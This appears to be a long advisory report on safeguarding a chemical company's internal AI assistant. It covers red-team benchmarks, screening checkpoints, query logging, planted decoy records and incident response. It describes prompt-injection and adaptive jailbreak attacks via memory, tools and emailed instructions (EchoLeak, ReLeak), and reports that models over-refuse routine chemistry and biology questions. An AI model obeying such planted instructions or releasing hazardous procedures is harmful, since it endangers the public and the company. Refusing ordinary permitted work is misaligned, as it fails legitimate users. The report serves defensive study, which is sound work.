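Automated judges are cheap to run, but their results on chemistry vary. *RAG-Safety-Bench* ran three safety classifiers on the same answers to questions about chemical weapons, and they flagged 15.8%, 19.0% and 33.0% of the answers as unsafe. Automated judges can also miss critical details. When Li and colleagues altered key values in harmful answers so that the procedures would no longer work, the scores from ordinary language-model judges barely changed.

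Human experts also need clear grading questions. In the *SciHazard* study, three doctoral candidates graded answers to 173 high-risk questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only 0.568 when they gave a single score for harmfulness. It rose to 0.811 when they judged whether someone could carry out the instructions, and to 0.768 when they judged how much the answer added to public knowledge. Fennmoor's chemists can use the same two grading questions, and the first should be easier for them because they can compare the answer with the original procedure.

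Grading took the *SciHazard* experts an average of 1.47 hours per sample. Fennmoor's four set-ups would produce 1,440 answers, and grading them all would take one chemist more than 2,100 hours, or over a year. Software can set aside the clear refusals, and a person can check a sample of them. If 150 answers remain, grading them takes about 220 hours. The graders should not know which set-up produced an answer, because they may judge the assistant more harshly if they know it had the procedure.

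The graded answers are hazardous, so Fennmoor should keep them under the same restrictions as the procedures and delete any it no longer needs. If an outside supplier runs the model, the company also needs the supplier's written permission before testing. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the suppliers' terms. A supplier may also flag the requests and keep them for years.

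### Adaptive requests and repeat tests

The GPT-6-Luna results are a good reason to include testers who can adapt to the assistant's replies. These testers can be a few people or software, and they should get a fixed number of attempts at each request so that Fennmoor can compare one version of the assistant with the next. They have to test the complete assistant, because An and colleagues found that most attack prompts developed against a model alone failed once the model had documents. A company that only replays old prompts could mistake that failure for safety.

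Lee and colleagues advise repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the way the software coordinates them changes. AstraZeneca's assistant went through three models, with a fourth planned, so following this advice could easily mean several tests a year. Fennmoor should also repeat the tests after changing the search settings or making large additions to the index, since either can give the model a procedure that earlier searches missed.

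A repeat test can cover just the model alone and the complete assistant, which halves the number of answers to 720, and chemists need to grade only those that aren't clear refusals. Fennmoor should test the model alone even if its name hasn't changed, because a supplier may update a hosted model without renaming it. If the complete assistant does worse than before and the model alone doesn't, the cause is probably something Fennmoor changed, and the company can restore the previous version while it finds out what.

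## Screening questions and answers for hazardous chemistry

Fennmoor's paired test only measures how often the assistant releases a hazardous procedure. To prevent releases, the company needs both the model's own refusals and software that checks the assistant's work while it answers.

### Where software can check

| Checkpoint | Information available there | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The user's wording and account | What the records contain and what the model will answer |
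| Retrieved passages | The text going to the model, with its hazard labels | The user's purpose, and anything the model knows from training |
| Tool results | Compounds and routes proposed by chemistry software, even if the user never named them | What the model will assemble from several harmless results |
| Saved memory | Notes and instructions from earlier sessions | Which later question will use them |
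| The final answer | Everything the user is about to receive | What the user already has from earlier answers |

Screening only the user's question can miss hazardous requests. If a chemist asks why batch 14 failed, only the retrieved record shows whether the batch was a dye or a poison. Screening the retrieved passages doesn't catch hazardous information that the model supplies from its training. A company that can run only one check should screen the final answer, because any information the assistant releases has to appear there. Because this check comes last, it can stop one bad answer but leaves a planted instruction in the assistant's memory, where it can affect the next task.

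Software for most of these checks already exists. *guardscope* (2026) describes toolkits that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and others that remove sensitive content from data sent to and from tools.

An answer can also look harmless by itself but hazardous when read with its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, compared a system that screened questions and answers separately with one that screened each answer together with its question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the separate system and 2 in 226,000 on the combined one, about half the rate. The comparison is rough because it relies on so few weaknesses in the combined system. The combined check used about 50% more computing power. The team later reduced the computing power needed by having a small model screen everything and pass about a tenth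 of it to a larger one.

The screening model reads the same confidential passages as the assistant, so a company that keeps its main model on its own machines should keep the screener there too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a downloadable screening model that puts chemical weapons in its strictest tier, which allows only a narrow range of harmless uses. That restriction may suit a public chatbot better than a chemical company.

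A general filter for toxic language is no substitute for screening designed for hazardous chemistry. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) tested one on matched biology requests that differed in risk. With two of the models tested, the filter blocked 4.4% and 7.7% of legitimate requests and was no better at picking out the risky ones.

### Complete procedures in a quarter of undefended runs

Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, tested both the problem and several defences in chemistry. They wrote 432 cases in which an attacker tries to steer a chemistry or materials assistant towards a hazardous procedure. The cases cover eight classes of hazard, six in chemistry and two in materials. The simulated assistant could always search the literature, and in some cases it could also predict properties, propose molecules, assess syntheses and remember earlier tasks.

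Some attacks were a single direct request. In the others, software adapted to the assistant's replies and attacked through later messages, chains of tools, search results or memory. An attack succeeded only if the final answer gave a complete procedure. Naming the substance or giving part of a route didn't count, so a company that also worries about partial routes would find more failures.

Without defences, the assistant released a complete hazardous procedure in 442 of 1,728 runs, or 25.6%. The rate was 8.6% with Gemini 3 Flash, 21.1% with Qwen3.5, 35.9% with GPT-5.1 and 36.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2. When other models acted as the attacker, the average rate ranged from 18.4% to 26.5%.

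Overall, the elaborate attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time, against 28.9% for direct requests. Attacks through memory had the highest rate, 35.4%, but that comes from only 96 runs, all in the set-up with the most tools. Fennmoor therefore needs to cover direct requests first, and can't assume that every hazardous request will arrive in the question.

Yao and colleagues also tested their cases on existing chemistry and materials agents. One that writes synthesis recipes completed 45.4% of the harmful tasks and 71.2% of matching harmless ones. Another, made up of several cooperating agents, completed only 1.5% of the harmful tasks, but it also completed only 4.9% of the harmless ones, so the low harmful rate mostly reflects a failure to complete tasks of either kind.

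Nobody tested whether the released procedures would work in a laboratory, so 25.6% is the rate of answers that look complete. The four models are also no longer the newest, but Lee and colleagues found that newer ones still comply with some adaptive requests.

### Six defences and their baselines

Each defence ran only against the attacks it could affect, so each has its own baseline. The relative reduction, shown in the last column, is the fairest way to compare them.

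| Defence | What it does | Success rate without it | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-hazard registry | Looks up compounds in a list of known hazards | 25.6% | 9.2% | 64% |
| Candidate check | Looks for known hazardous compounds as the assistant proposes or releases them | 25.6% | 11.0% | 57% |
| Tool filter | Allows only tools relevant to the original task | 24.6% | 15.0% | 39% |
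| Injection detector | Screens tool results and memory for planted instructions | 25.9% | 19.1% | 26% |
| Repeated task | Reminds the model of the original task at every turn | 25.9% | 20.4% | 21% |
| Marking outside text | Tells the model to treat that text as data | 25.9% | 22.5% | 13% |

The four general defences deal with planted text, so they don't protect against a user who asks directly. The two chemistry checks did better even though they covered every kind of attack. However, the test favoured them because all its cases involve publicly known hazards, which are what a registry contains.

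Even then, 159 runs got past the registry. It cut GPT-5.1's failures from 155 to 24 but DeepSeek's only from 159 to 100. A lookup should work about equally well for any model, so DeepSeek may have referred to compounds in ways the lookup missed, or it may have carried on after a warning that made the other models stop. If the second explanation is right, Fennmoor would do better to have software withhold the answer than to rely on the model to stop after a warning.

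The comparison used only harmful cases, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work each defence would block.

### Unfamiliar compounds and overcautious alerts

Customs officers have had the registry problem for years. *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (Stimson Center, 2023) explains why they struggle to match a shipping form to a control list. One chemical can have many names, and its salts and other close variants have their own registry numbers. Several control lists overlap but do not agree. Some entries describe a family of compounds, including ones nobody has made yet, so no list of names can cover them.

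Software can solve part of this by converting each name into a molecular structure and comparing structures. CMF-CW, a free tool from American University, does this for several major control lists and recognises members of listed families. It is a web application, so Fennmoor should find out where the structures go before anyone enters an unpublished product.

Structure matching still misses dangerous compounds outside the listed families. It also fails if the text contains no recognisable compound. Industrial records often refer to "intermediate 3" or an in-house product code, so Fennmoor's registry needs a table that links those codes to structures.

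The model's own judgement might seem a good backup for unfamiliar compounds, but it weakens there too. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, asked 11 models how to make various molecules, some harmless and some controlled or dangerous. They combined the share of harmless requests a model answered, c, with the share of the others it refused, q:

score = √(c × q)

A model scores zero if it refuses everything or answers everything. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on established controlled substances but 67% on designer drugs, many of which are chemically related to controlled substances. Claude Fable 5 scored 84% and 80%. Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost every dangerous target but also about 95% of the harmless ones, and scored about 23%. Refusal rates also depended on how the request identified the molecule, varying by about 15 percentage points in one category.

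Structural alerts are another way to catch unfamiliar compounds. An alert is a molecular fragment that often appears in toxic substances, and software flags any molecule that contains it. *SApredictor* checks 1,834 alerts for 22 kinds of toxicity. Its developers caution that alerts flag many non-toxic compounds, and that a compound without alerts isn't necessarily safe.

The best figures on false alarms come from research on drug side effects rather than weapons. *Machine Learning for Predicting Risk of Drug-Induced Autoimmune Diseases* found that a set of 171 alerts flagged 46% of the drugs that did not cause such diseases. Alerts are still somewhat informative, since *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* cites an analysis that found them in 55 of 68 drugs with serious warnings or withdrawals. But *Prediction and mechanistic analysis of drug-induced liver injury (DILI)*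 found one liver-toxicity alert, a fragment related to aniline, in 422 marketed drugs. Dye making relies on aniline chemistry, so this alert alone would flag much of Fennmoor's ordinary work.

Alerts are more useful for labelling the archive than for screening answers. Fennmoor's hazard team could run them once over the 16,880 procedures in the "neither" group and reread the ones that several alerts flag. A false alarm would then take up a few minutes of a chemist's time instead of blocking a colleague's question.

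### Letting the model suggest without letting it release

Checking a compound against a list cannot show whether a question about a toxic compound concerns an insecticide or a poison. In *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents*, He, Guan and colleagues (2023) tried to add this context with SciGuard, an agent that sits between users and chemistry software. A language model reads the request, looks up hazards and regulations, runs tools such as toxicity predictors, and can consider earlier questions. It then answers, asks for confirmation or refuses.

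On 432 risky requests, GPT-4 alone scored 4.89 out of 5 for harmlessness and 5.00 with SciGuard, so it had almost no room to improve. A harder set of 60 requests, designed to get around safeguards, is more informative. On that set, SciGuard raised GPT-4's score from 4.33 to 5.00, but it raised the score of Mixtral, a weaker open model, only from 2.85 to 3.43. The protection seems to depend heavily on the underlying model. He, Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that SciGuard relies partly on what users say about their purpose, which may be false.

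In *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) propose that the model may interpret a request and suggest an action, but other software should decide whether the action happens. For automated laboratories, they recommend identity checks, restrictions on chemical stocks, lists of allowed actions, approval in stages, and an emergency stop that works independently of the model. They argue that safety can't depend solely on one generative model approving another, as it would at a company that relied on SciGuard alone.

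The same separation works for text. Fennmoor's model can write a draft that the user doesn't see. A release program then looks up the hazard labels of the passages the draft draws on, converts the compounds in the draft to structures, and checks those structures against the registry. If the draft contains a substantially complete hazardous procedure, the program removes the procedure and keeps the advice on safe handling. If the assistant can also order chemicals or start equipment, a named chemist needs to approve each of those actions separately.

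Deciding whether a procedure is "substantially complete" takes judgement, so a language model will probably have to help with screening. Fennmoor can limit the damage from the model's mistakes by allowing it to make a decision stricter, but never to release something that the labels or the registry have blocked.

### Twenty false alarms a day

Suppose one in 10,000 of Fennmoor's questions is malicious, the checks catch 90% of those, and they raise a false alarm on 2% of the others. With 1,000 questions a day:

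malicious questions caught = 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.90 = 0.09 a day

false alarms = 999.9 × 0.02 ≈ 20 a day

The checks catch about one malicious question every 11 working days and raise some 220 false alarms for each one they catch, although they are right about 98% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) describes this as the base-rate fallacy, in which a detector with good scores produces mostly false alarms because the event it looks for is rare.

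Even if the checks caught 99% of malicious questions, there would still be about 200 false alarms for each catch, hardly an improvement. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would leave about 22. The assumed rate of one malicious question in 10,000 is also rather pessimistic, since it means about 25 a year from 300 employees. At one in a million, Fennmoor would get one every four years and about 22,000 false alarms for each catch. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) warns that false alarms can overwhelm human auditors. A reviewer who has never seen a real case will also be tempted to approve everything.

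Measured rates suggest that 2% is possible but optimistic for chemistry. In medicine, *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two open filters that each blocked over 98% of harmful questions, with false-alarm rates of 1.3% and 6.4%. Those rates would mean 13 and 64 false alarms a day at Fennmoor. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused between 38 and 75 of 800 routine questions about molecules, such as their weight or number of rings. That is 5% to 9%, which would be roughly 50 to 90 questions a day at Fennmoor.

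A company that rents its model may get such refusals from the supplier's filters, regardless of its own checks. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals of ordinary medical exam questions. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, it cut the number of biology questions that the system passes to a less capable model by about 85%, but the system still passed on questions about toxicology and molecular design.

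A model's refusals are also a poor way to detect hazardous material. In a test with biological sequences, *BioFirewall* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins but also 37.6% of the harmless items.

Fennmoor should also ask how a supplier counts false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a system that can allow, deny or refer a request to a person. Its false-alarm rate was 1.51% counting only denials and 11.70% counting referrals too. At Fennmoor, those rates mean 15 and 117 false alarms a day, and the referrals are the ones that take up staff time.

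### Reserving human review for the riskiest questions

Fennmoor could have people review only the alarms on questions for which the search returned a passage from one of the 120 hazardous procedures in the index. If the search returned seven passages at random for each question, about 4% of questions (1 − 0.994⁷), or 40 a day, would retrieve at least one such passage.

These questions look more suspicious than most, so suppose 10% of the harmless ones raise an alarm. Suppose also that 80% of malicious questions fall into this group, while the rest are meant to draw on the model's own knowledge. Each review takes ten minutes.

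| Alarms that people review | False alarms a day | Malicious questions caught a day | False alarms per catch | Time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0.09 | About 220 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Only those involving a hazardous procedure | 4 | 0.072 | About 56 | 40 minutes |

For the other 16 false alarms, the release program withholds the answer automatically, explains why and lets the user ask for a review. If a quarter of these users ask, that adds four reviews a day, and the total is still well under half the original load. Someone planning harm probably won't ask, so Fennmoor would block that person's question without anybody noticing. A reviewer should therefore also read a small sample of the automatic blocks each week.

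### Harmless secrets pass the hazard check

If a contractor asks for the order of additions that gives Fennmoor's best dye its yield, every hazard check will pass the answer, because the dye is harmless. The same is true of all 2,970 secret procedures in the index, so Fennmoor still needs its permissions and extraction limits.

However, before the release program shows any answer, including a stored one, it can check whether the user still has permission to read every passage the answer is based on.

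## Monitoring use and responding to a suspected leak

Fennmoor's release program checks each answer separately. Someone who asks ten permitted questions a day for three weeks will pass every check, and the company can notice the pattern only if it logs every answer the account receives and has a person read the log.

### What to log

For each question, the log should record the account, the device, the time, the permission decision and the version of the index. It should also list the passages the search returned, the ones the model read and the ones the answer drew on. Investigators need these as separate lists because a passage that the search found but the release program held back hasn't leaked.

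Fennmoor can log passages by identifier. At about 7,000 identifiers a day, or 1.75 million in a working year, the file would be small. If the company logged the text instead, the log would gradually become a copy of the archive without project permissions. Identifiers only work if Fennmoor also keeps old versions of its records, so that someone can look up what a passage contained when it was logged.

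Questions and answers are harder to handle because they contain secrets in people's own words. But an investigator has to read the answers to know what a user received, since the model may have left out a temperature or got it wrong. Fennmoor keeps most answers for 30 days, and keeps those that drew on a secret or hazardous procedure for a year. The long-term log therefore concentrates its most sensitive material, so Fennmoor encrypts those answers with a separate key for each project and requires two people to open them.

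### Telling a collector from a busy chemist

Counting questions is a poor way to spot someone collecting procedures. The table compares two invented accounts over ten working days.

| | Chemist fixing a bad batch | Someone collecting procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 60 |
| Passages returned | 2,100 | 420 |
| Different passages | 250 | 360 |
| Different passages as a share of the total | 12% | 86% |
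| Procedures read in full | 6 | 15 |

A limit of 20 questions a day would block a chemist doing legitimate work but fail to catch someone collecting confidential procedures. The chemist keeps returning to the same few records, whereas the person collecting procedures rarely sees the same passage twice.

New employees and people writing reviews of past work also read widely. Fennmoor can therefore compare the records opened from an account with the electronic notebook, because a chemist who reads about a purification will often try it within a few weeks. It can also check whether someone is using an account to read procedures from beginning to end or to repeatedly request records it has no access to, and whether the account's activity rises sharply shortly before its owner resigns. Any of these can have an innocent explanation.

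If Fennmoor checked all 300 accounts every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would get three false alarms a week, or about 150 a year, when there might be only one real collector. If an alarm required two unrelated signs, each with a 1% error rate, there would be only one or two false alarms a year. The number would be higher in practice because the signs are related. For example, a new employee reads widely and hasn't run any experiments yet. A five-minute call to a project leader would resolve most of these alarms.

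### Rate limits and planted records

A rate limit gives the reviewer time to make that decision. Fennmoor limits the number of new secret procedures an account can read, and counts a procedure once the account has received half of its passages. At a limit of five a day, copying one project's 90 secret procedures takes 18 working days instead of one night. The limit helps only if someone checks the log during that time.

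Planted fictitious records give a clearer signal. Each describes an invented product that nobody has a reason to look up, so an account whose searches keep finding them is probably being used to collect everything it can access. Unlike the invented procedures in the extraction test, these records have to be in the live index, so Fennmoor's software removes them from the search results before the model reads anything, and only the log shows that the search found them.

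If an account can reach k planted records and someone collects a random share s of everything within reach, the chance of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With ten planted records among an account's 500 procedures, a thief who takes 20% of the procedures has an 89% chance of triggering the alarm, and one who takes 5% has a 40% chance. A thief who wants only one dye will almost certainly not trigger it. Because searches by meaning also return near matches, a user may retrieve one planted record by accident, but two in a week justify a phone call.

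Putting an invented report number or colleague's name on the cover page of a real report can help trace a leak, because finding that detail in a rival's files is good evidence of where the text came from. The amounts and reaction conditions should never contain planted errors, since a chemist may rely on them.

### The cost to staff

The questions chemists ask reveal a lot about them, such as who is struggling with a project or who is pregnant and worried about a solvent. If chemists think their manager reads the query log, they will stop asking embarrassing questions, which in a laboratory are often about safety.

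EU data-protection law requires employers to keep staff monitoring proportionate and to tell staff about it, and German works councils usually have a say in such systems. Fennmoor publishes a description of what it logs and bars managers from using the log in performance reviews. Reviewers see an account code instead of a name until an alarm justifies revealing it. This makes reviews somewhat less accurate, because a reviewer who sees only a code doesn't know, for example, that the user changed projects last week. The software can show the project change without revealing the name.

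### EchoLeak and its successors

Watching for unusual users doesn't help if an outsider can get information through an honest employee's account. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a flaw that allowed this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches a worker's emails, chats and files. The firm named the flaw EchoLeak. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, an outsider could email specially worded instructions to an employee, and Copilot could then disclose company information without the employee clicking on anything.

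Copilot could have exposed anything sensitive that the employee had access to without any permission check failing, because it was working with the employee's own rights. The Spanish government's entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers after about five months and promised additional defences. Customers had nothing to install, so they had no patch to inspect. They learned about the flaw in June, so a company that kept its logs for 90 days would have had no record of January, when Aim Security found it. This is a good reason for Fennmoor to keep its passage identifiers for at least a year.

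Similar flaws have kept appearing. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another in almost the same words, and it too had already been fixed, with no known exploitation. In December, Cato AI Labs disclosed three more, together called ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knows of no real thefts using ReLeak, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls it a "campaign", which suggests a series of them.

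Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, blames the way assistants process trusted and untrusted text together. Fennmoor's archive also mixes the two, since it includes suppliers' certificates, contract manufacturers' reports and patents, any of which could carry planted instructions. Fennmoor should keep outsiders' documents in a separate index and not search them in the same conversation as secret procedures. This will annoy chemists who want to compare a patent with the company's own process, since they may have to do it by hand.

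The assistant also shouldn't be able to contact outside addresses. In the ReLeak case, a documented block on outbound traffic failed, so Fennmoor should enforce its own block on the company network and log every attempt to get past it. Companies that rent an assistant should also check its default settings. Microsoft now lets administrators keep external emails out of the material Copilot retrieves, but this restriction is off by default (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*).

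### Copilot and the confidential emails

The other well-documented Copilot failure did not involve an attacker. In early 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though customers had set policies to prevent this. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft attributed the failure to "a code issue" that affected the sent and draft folders. Inboxes were unaffected. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for health-service staff in England, according to the news outlet Ada Derana.

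The bug came to light on 21 January, and Microsoft later fixed it with a configuration update for customers worldwide. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". If so, users saw only summaries of messages in their own mailboxes, and nobody learned a colleague's secret directly from Copilot.

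That makes the failure less serious than EchoLeak could have been, though it would still matter in a chemical company. Suppose a process chemist labels an email about a new order of additions as confidential, and the assistant includes the details in a summary of the month's work. The summary has no label, and the chemist may send it to forty people without noticing that it contains confidential details.

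The exclusion rule worked in one folder and failed in two others, so a company has to test every place where text is stored. Fennmoor puts a harmless, restricted test document in each of its 33 project indexes, the common index, the saved conversations and the stored answers. Every morning, it tries to retrieve all 36 documents through a test account that has no permission to read them. If any document is returned, an engineer investigates before the chemists arrive.

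Both cases involve office software, so applying their lessons to synthesis records is an inference. Neither shows how often assistants leak information. In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the company has seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing material information to employees who shouldn't have had it. He gives no numbers, and Zenity sells products for controlling such agents, but his account is plausible because many old files have overly broad permissions.

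### Poison questions and the police

When someone asks for a dangerous procedure, closing the account may not be enough. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate". The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow.

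OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities. It told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and refers cases to the police when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. That threshold looks hard to apply, judging by one case in the Journal's report. According to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a user got detailed instructions for making a poison and then expressed a wish to kill their parents.

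No US law directly requires AI companies to report such users, although a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in May 2026 would require them to report evidence of dangerous threats. The question had already come up after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (Fernholz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 over chats describing gun violence, and that its staff had debated contacting the police but decided against it. In November 2026, a man in Charlotte sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given his estranged wife detailed help with a plan to poison him (700WLW, *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations.

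Companies have good reasons not to report every suspicious question. Novelists and worried parents ask about poisons too, and many weak reports could make a serious one easy to miss. People might also stop asking what to do after an accidental poisoning. But a banned user can open another account or go to another service, where nobody knows what they asked before. The company that bans someone may be the only one that has seen both the request and the stated purpose.

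Fennmoor should have a lower threshold than OpenAI for calling the police. It has 300 users, knows their names and can talk to them, so it would rarely have to decide whether to call. Its chemists also have laboratories and materials, which most ChatGPT users lack. Fennmoor calls the police on the same day if a user says they want to hurt someone, or if a complete hazardous procedure may have reached a person the company can't identify. If a question is strange but neither condition applies, a colleague from the hazard team talks to the user first.

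### Fennmoor's first 72 hours

At 8:40 a.m., an alarm shows that searches from one process chemist's account returned two planted records overnight. The duty engineer suspends the account, ends its open sessions and cancels any access keys it has issued, because changing the password alone could leave someone logged in. The account had permission to read everything it received, so the other 299 users keep working. If it had received records it wasn't permitted to read, the fault would be in the assistant, and Fennmoor would have to switch it off for everyone.

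Nobody yet knows what someone has read through the account, so a manager's suggestion to leave it open to catch the thief is hard to defend. It might be defensible if only dye recipes were at risk.

By 9:30, the company has stopped all automatic deletion and copied the logs to storage that staff can't alter. It also asks its suppliers to preserve their records. Someone phones the chemist only after these steps, because a guilty employee might delete evidence if warned. The chemist has been on leave for three weeks and hasn't logged in. Somebody has stolen the account, and the company could have caught this on the first day by comparing logins with the leave calendar.

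The investigators spend the rest of the day working out which procedures the thief reached. They use a local model to sort the log, because pasting it into a public chatbot would cause a second leak. The thief asked 410 questions over 12 working days. The search returned 2,870 passages, 900 of them distinct, from 140 procedures. The answers revealed important parts of 38 secret procedures, and the full text of 22 of them. The thief also asked for one hazardous procedure. The release program withheld it, but four later answers on other subjects each included a piece of it.

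Two teams now assess the losses separately. The hazard team combines the four pieces and concludes by 10 p.m. that a trained chemist could work out what is missing. The commercial team needs two more days. At the disputed Enviro Tech average, the 38 secrets are worth about $1 million to a rival, but the 22 complete ones probably account for most of that.

The safety director calls the police at 10:40 p.m., 14 hours after the alarm, without waiting for the commercial team. On Wednesday, Fennmoor checks whether the thief's device has used any other accounts, and the lawyers start preparing an injunction and assessing whether the thief's location makes the theft an export. They also find that three of the stolen procedures belong to a partner, whose contract requires prompt notice.

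On Thursday, the company reports the breach to the data-protection authority because the stolen records contain employees' names. EU law normally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. Engineers also change the release program so that it checks each new answer against the hazardous pieces of information the account has already received.

| Who hears | When | What they learn | What Fennmoor keeps back |
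|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Tuesday night | The hazardous substance, the login records, and which purchases might be a warning sign | The 38 secret procedures |
| Partner | Wednesday | Which of its three procedures the thief read | Everyone else's procedures |
| Data-protection authority | Thursday | Whose personal data the records contain | Process details |
| Staff | Thursday | How the thief got in and how to protect their accounts | Which procedures the thief read |

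### Silence or disclosure

Fennmoor has commercial reasons to say as little as possible. A public statement could show the thief which records are valuable and encourage rivals to look for them, and a defendant could later use it to argue that the company's security was poor. But protecting the public requires a fast report to people who can watch for purchases and find the thief.

The company can avoid most of this conflict by treating the two kinds of loss separately. The police need to know about one hazardous procedure, which the company can disclose in confidence, but they don't need a dye recipe. If Fennmoor had assessed all 39 procedures together, its lawyers might have delayed telling the police about the hazardous one until they had finished with the other 38.

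The conflict is harder to avoid when a procedure is both secret and hazardous, because explaining the danger may mean explaining the process. Fennmoor should still tell the police, even if it risks losing the secret. Its written policy lets the safety director decide without asking the commercial side, since a manager who is about to lose a valuable process is badly placed to judge how dangerous it is.

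A public warning is a separate decision that Fennmoor leaves to the authorities, who may know whether anyone has tried to buy the materials. A warning could help suppliers and hospitals recognise a problem, but it could also advertise that the procedure is in circulation.

Secrecy can also protect other companies for a time. If the leak had come from a flaw in a product that many firms use, announcing it before the vendor had a fix would have shown attackers where to look. But during the five months that Microsoft worked on a fix for EchoLeak, customers who didn't know about the flaw couldn't decide whether to keep their most sensitive files away from Copilot. Fennmoor would report such a flaw to the vendor immediately and ask for a date by which the vendor will tell other customers. If a hazardous procedure had already leaked through the flaw, Fennmoor would tell the police the same day,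 whatever date the vendor proposed.
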